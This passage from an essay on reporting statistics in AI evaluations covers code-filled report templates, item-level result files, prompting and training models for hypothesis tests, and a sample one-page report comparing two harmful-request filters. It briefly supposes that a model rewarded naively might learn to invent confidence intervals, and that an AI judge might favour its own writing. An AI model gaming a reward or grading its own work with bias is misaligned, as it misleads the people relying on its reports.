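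Calculating the figures in code isn't enough if the model then decides which ones to use. Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, describes Redo.io, a platform that helps lawyers in California look for racial bias in sentencing. Ordinary code applies three statistical methods side by side. The odds ratio divides the odds of a sentence in one group by the odds in another, the relative risk does the same with probabilities, and a chi-square test checks whether group and sentence are associated. GPT-5-mini receives the results with their intervals, p-values and sample sizes, and writes the report. People with training in statistics and an AI judge scored 30 reports from 0 to 1. These are some of the average scores:

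| What the report had to explain | AI judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| p-values | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Interval for the odds ratio | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Limitations of the data | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Differences between the statistical methods | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sample size behind the odds ratio | 0.49 | 0.61 |

GPT-5-mini often gave the number of people in each group but didn't explain what a small group meant for the result. It had all the figures, so more calculation wouldn't have helped. GPT-5-mini was also the judge and could have favoured its own writing, but it gave lower scores than the human raters did on most points. It is an older, small model, and a current one might do better.

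Komarla rejects fixed templates because a rule-based system would need 16,384 of them to cover every combination of the statistics. That is a good reason to have a language model write the interpretation, but not the basic facts, since one sentence with blanks can state any score, interval and sample size.

A safer design gives the model even less freedom with numbers:

1. Code calculates each figure and saves it under a descriptive name, such as "recall_filter_b".
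2. Code builds the tables and the sentence with the main result.
3. The model writes the rest, using the saved names where it needs figures.
4. Code replaces the names with the values, and rejects the draft if the model typed any digits itself.

This would prevent most of the misattributed numbers that provenance checks are meant to catch, although the model could still use the wrong name. It wouldn't stop the model from writing "clearly better" next to an interval that includes zero, so a person should check the verdict against the rule the evaluators set in advance.

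A fault in the code would also appear in every report. Before using the software, the evaluator can run it on 1,000 made-up rows with Filter B's counts and check that it returns a recall of 90%, with an interval of 79% to 96%.

### Releasing the item-level results

Readers can calculate what the text omits if they have a file with one row for each item and run. Luo and colleagues similarly call for the submission of logs and code with AI-written papers. A useful file needs only a few columns:

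| Column | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Item and group | Calculate paired and clustered intervals |
| True class and who assigned it | Build the confusion matrix |
| The system's verdict | Score it by another rule |
| Status: answered, refused, timed out or invalid | Count failures differently |
| Run number | Measure the spread between runs |
| Grader's version and verdict | Correct for the grader's mistakes |

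The file can list item numbers instead of the test questions. Item numbers are enough for all of these calculations, so a developer can keep a benchmark secret or protect customers' messages. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including its statement in the report.

Publishing only summary files is much less reliable. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that check whether a paper's references are real, and released 42 result files. Fourteen gave a coverage of 1.0, meaning that the tool had reached a verdict on every reference, but also gave a nonzero count of references without a verdict. In the worst case, DeepSeek-R1 had no verdict on 180 of 831 references, so its true coverage was 0.783.

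Technical errors caused the 180 missing verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged about 32% of the real references it judged, compared with 62% on another part of the benchmark. Someone who trusted the coverage of 1.0 would think the 32% rate applied to the whole test set. In a separate test on recent papers, errors removed 151 of 448 references, including all 148 fake ones, so nobody could calculate how many fakes the model would catch.

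Kim and colleagues disclosed the fault and took the coverage figures in their paper from another file. They also released the verdict on each reference for every language model in their main table, so readers can recalculate those results. They released only a summary for the simplest tool, which looks up each reference's digital identifier, so anyone who wants its interval or confusion matrix by type of error has to run the tool again.

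The individual verdicts also let readers change the definition of an error. A reference may name a real paper but give the wrong conference, and people disagree about whether that is a hallucination. If it isn't, flagging it is a false accusation, and a rule-based checker does better than a system that passes the checker's undecided cases to a language model. The order is reversed if such references count as hallucinations, and readers couldn't tell that from an interval around either score.

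Undefined columns cause similar problems. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review, lists corrections to its own text, including one to a table column called "coverage" that mixed two measures. For some systems the column gave the share of outputs that passed a verification step, and for another it came from how often the scorer declined to give a verdict. The researchers split the column in two and retracted a test that had compared the values. They had also left out a caveat, required by a sealed appendix, that some of one system's results came from runs that produced no text. Because the requirement was in writing, the omission was clearly a breach.

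Software can catch many of these faults before anyone publishes the file. It can reject a file with an undefined column and check that coverage equals the number of verdicts divided by the number of items. It should also record the version of the test data and of the tool. Only three of the 42 *HALLMARK* files identify the data scored and the time of the run, and none records the tool's version.

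### Asking the model to do better

Explicit requests can work. In the eye study, Claude almost always ran diagnostic checks once the researchers asked for them. It is less clear whether a general request to report uncertainty improves the statistics or only the wording.

In *I Prompted 5 Frontier LLMs to “Report Uncertainty”*, Patibandla compared prompts on five difficult tasks from his own benchmark, RealDataAgentBench. The average score for statistical validity was 0.28 with an ordinary prompt, 0.31 with a request for confidence intervals and p-values, and 0.47 with guidelines and an instruction to act as a careful statistician.

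This is weak evidence. Patibandla self-published the experiment, tested only five tasks, reported no intervals for the scores and was promoting his own software. He concludes that the models only got better at sounding like statisticians. But he also writes that his scorer checks for correct calculations rather than keywords. If so, the rise to 0.47 would be a real improvement. If the scorer rewards wording instead, its scores don't measure validity. A better test would give the model stored results and count separately how many reports contain an interval and how many of those intervals match a recalculation.

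Training can make the calculations themselves more accurate. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to test hypotheses. Each model receives a question and a dataset, chooses a statistical test, runs it, and reports a p-value and a conclusion. The study generated 8,642 artificial tasks with known answers. The models first learned from worked solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then practised on their own. For each attempt, 90% of the reward depended on how close the p-value was to the correct one and 10% on the conclusion.

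They tested the result on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from published research and teaching materials. These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded on the 222 hard tasks:

| Model | Right conclusion | Right conclusion and accurate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, before training | 37.5 | 13.2 |
| The same model after training | 63.4 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 30.5 |

The standard for an accurate p-value was fairly loose. If the right answer was 0.03, anything from about 0.008 to 0.05 passed. GPT-5.4's p-values still failed in seven out of ten attempts, though the model reached the right conclusion in more than half. A report that gave only the conclusion would make the analysis look much more reliable than it was.

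Part of the improvement came from the model completing more tasks. Across all 425 tasks, technical failures fell from 43.5% to 8.5%, while wrong choices of method fell from 11.8% to 6.8%. The training also didn't reward the model for complete reporting, such as giving an interval, the sample size or the results of other analyses, and P-Bench doesn't test for these.

Researchers could reward complete reports in the same way, but the reward would have to depend on whether each interval matched the stored results. Otherwise the model might learn to invent intervals.

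### A one-page report on Filter B

People may not read a fuller report. One of Kirgis and colleagues' graders, for example, found a heavily hedged paper hard to follow. The report should therefore start with the figures the conclusion depends on, with their intervals, and put the supporting detail after them, so that someone who stops after three lines still knows the most important results.

Here is such a report for a company choosing between the two filters. It uses the confusion matrices from the start, and the other details are invented. All intervals are 95% intervals.

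| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | B catches more than twice as many harmful requests as A but wrongly blocks more harmless ones. If 0.5% of real requests are harmful, B is better when one missed harmful request is as bad as about 10 or more wrong blocks (possible range 4 to 24). |
| Harmful requests blocked | B: 45 of 50 (90%; 79% to 96%). A: 20 of 50 (40%; 28% to 54%). Difference: 50 points (32 to 64). Only B blocked 27 and only A blocked 2. |
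| Harmless requests blocked | B: 35 of 950 (3.7%; 2.7% to 5.1%). A: 10 of 950 (1.1%; 0.6% to 1.9%). Difference: 2.6 points (1.4 to 3.8). Only B blocked 29 and only A blocked 4. |
| B's confusion matrix | Harmful: 45 blocked, 5 let through. Harmless: 35 blocked, 915 let through. No timeouts or invalid outputs. |
| B's precision | 56% in the test (45 of 80; 45% to 67%), where 5% of requests are harmful. About 11% if 0.5% are harmful. |
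| Worst error | One of the 5 missed requests asked how to build a bomb. |
| Intervals | Wilson for single rates and Bonett-Price for differences. They cover the choice of requests only. |
| Runs | Two started, one completed. A server failure stopped the first before anyone saw a score. |
| Labels | Two people labelled every request. They disagreed on 12, which count as harmless. |
| Analysis plan | Fixed two days before the first run. No departures. |
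| Other defensible analysis | If the 12 disputed requests count as harmful, B blocks 54 of 62 harmful requests (87%) and 26 of 938 harmless ones (2.8%). |
| Not measured | Variation between runs. Recall by language, because each language has only 10 harmful requests. |
| Files | Results for each request and filter, scoring script, run log. |

The page leaves out accuracy because it is the same for both filters. The range of 4 to 24 in the first row comes from putting the two differences at opposite ends of their intervals, so it is wider than a 95% interval would be. A company that considers a missed request 50 times as bad as a wrong block can choose B with some confidence, but one that considers it 12 times as bad can't be sure from this test which filter to choose.

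Code could fill in every number in the table. The language model would write the conclusion and describe the worst error, and a person would check both.

### Checking it in ten minutes

A reader with little time should start with the checks that are most likely to change the decision:

1. **Read the conclusion and find the figures behind it (one minute).** Here they are the two rates of blocking. If the report gives only a rating or an average, the reader should ask for the counts before going further.
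2. **Add up the matrix (one minute).** The four counts must total 1,000, and 45 of 50 must equal the stated 90%.
3. **Check the number of items behind each interval (one minute).** With 50 harmful requests, the interval for recall should be about 17 points wide. A width of 4 points would point to the wrong denominator.
4. **Compare the test with real use (two minutes).** The reader should estimate what share of real requests are harmful and look for the precision at that share.
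5. **Look for a result that would reverse the decision (two minutes).** The other defensible analysis, the worst error and the list of things not measured are the places to look.
6. **Read the entries on runs and the analysis plan (one minute).** Several completed runs with only one reported score would need an explanation.
7. **Open the results file (two minutes).** Filter the rows for harmful requests and count how many B blocked. If the answer isn't 45, or the file is missing, the reader should get an explanation before acting on the report.
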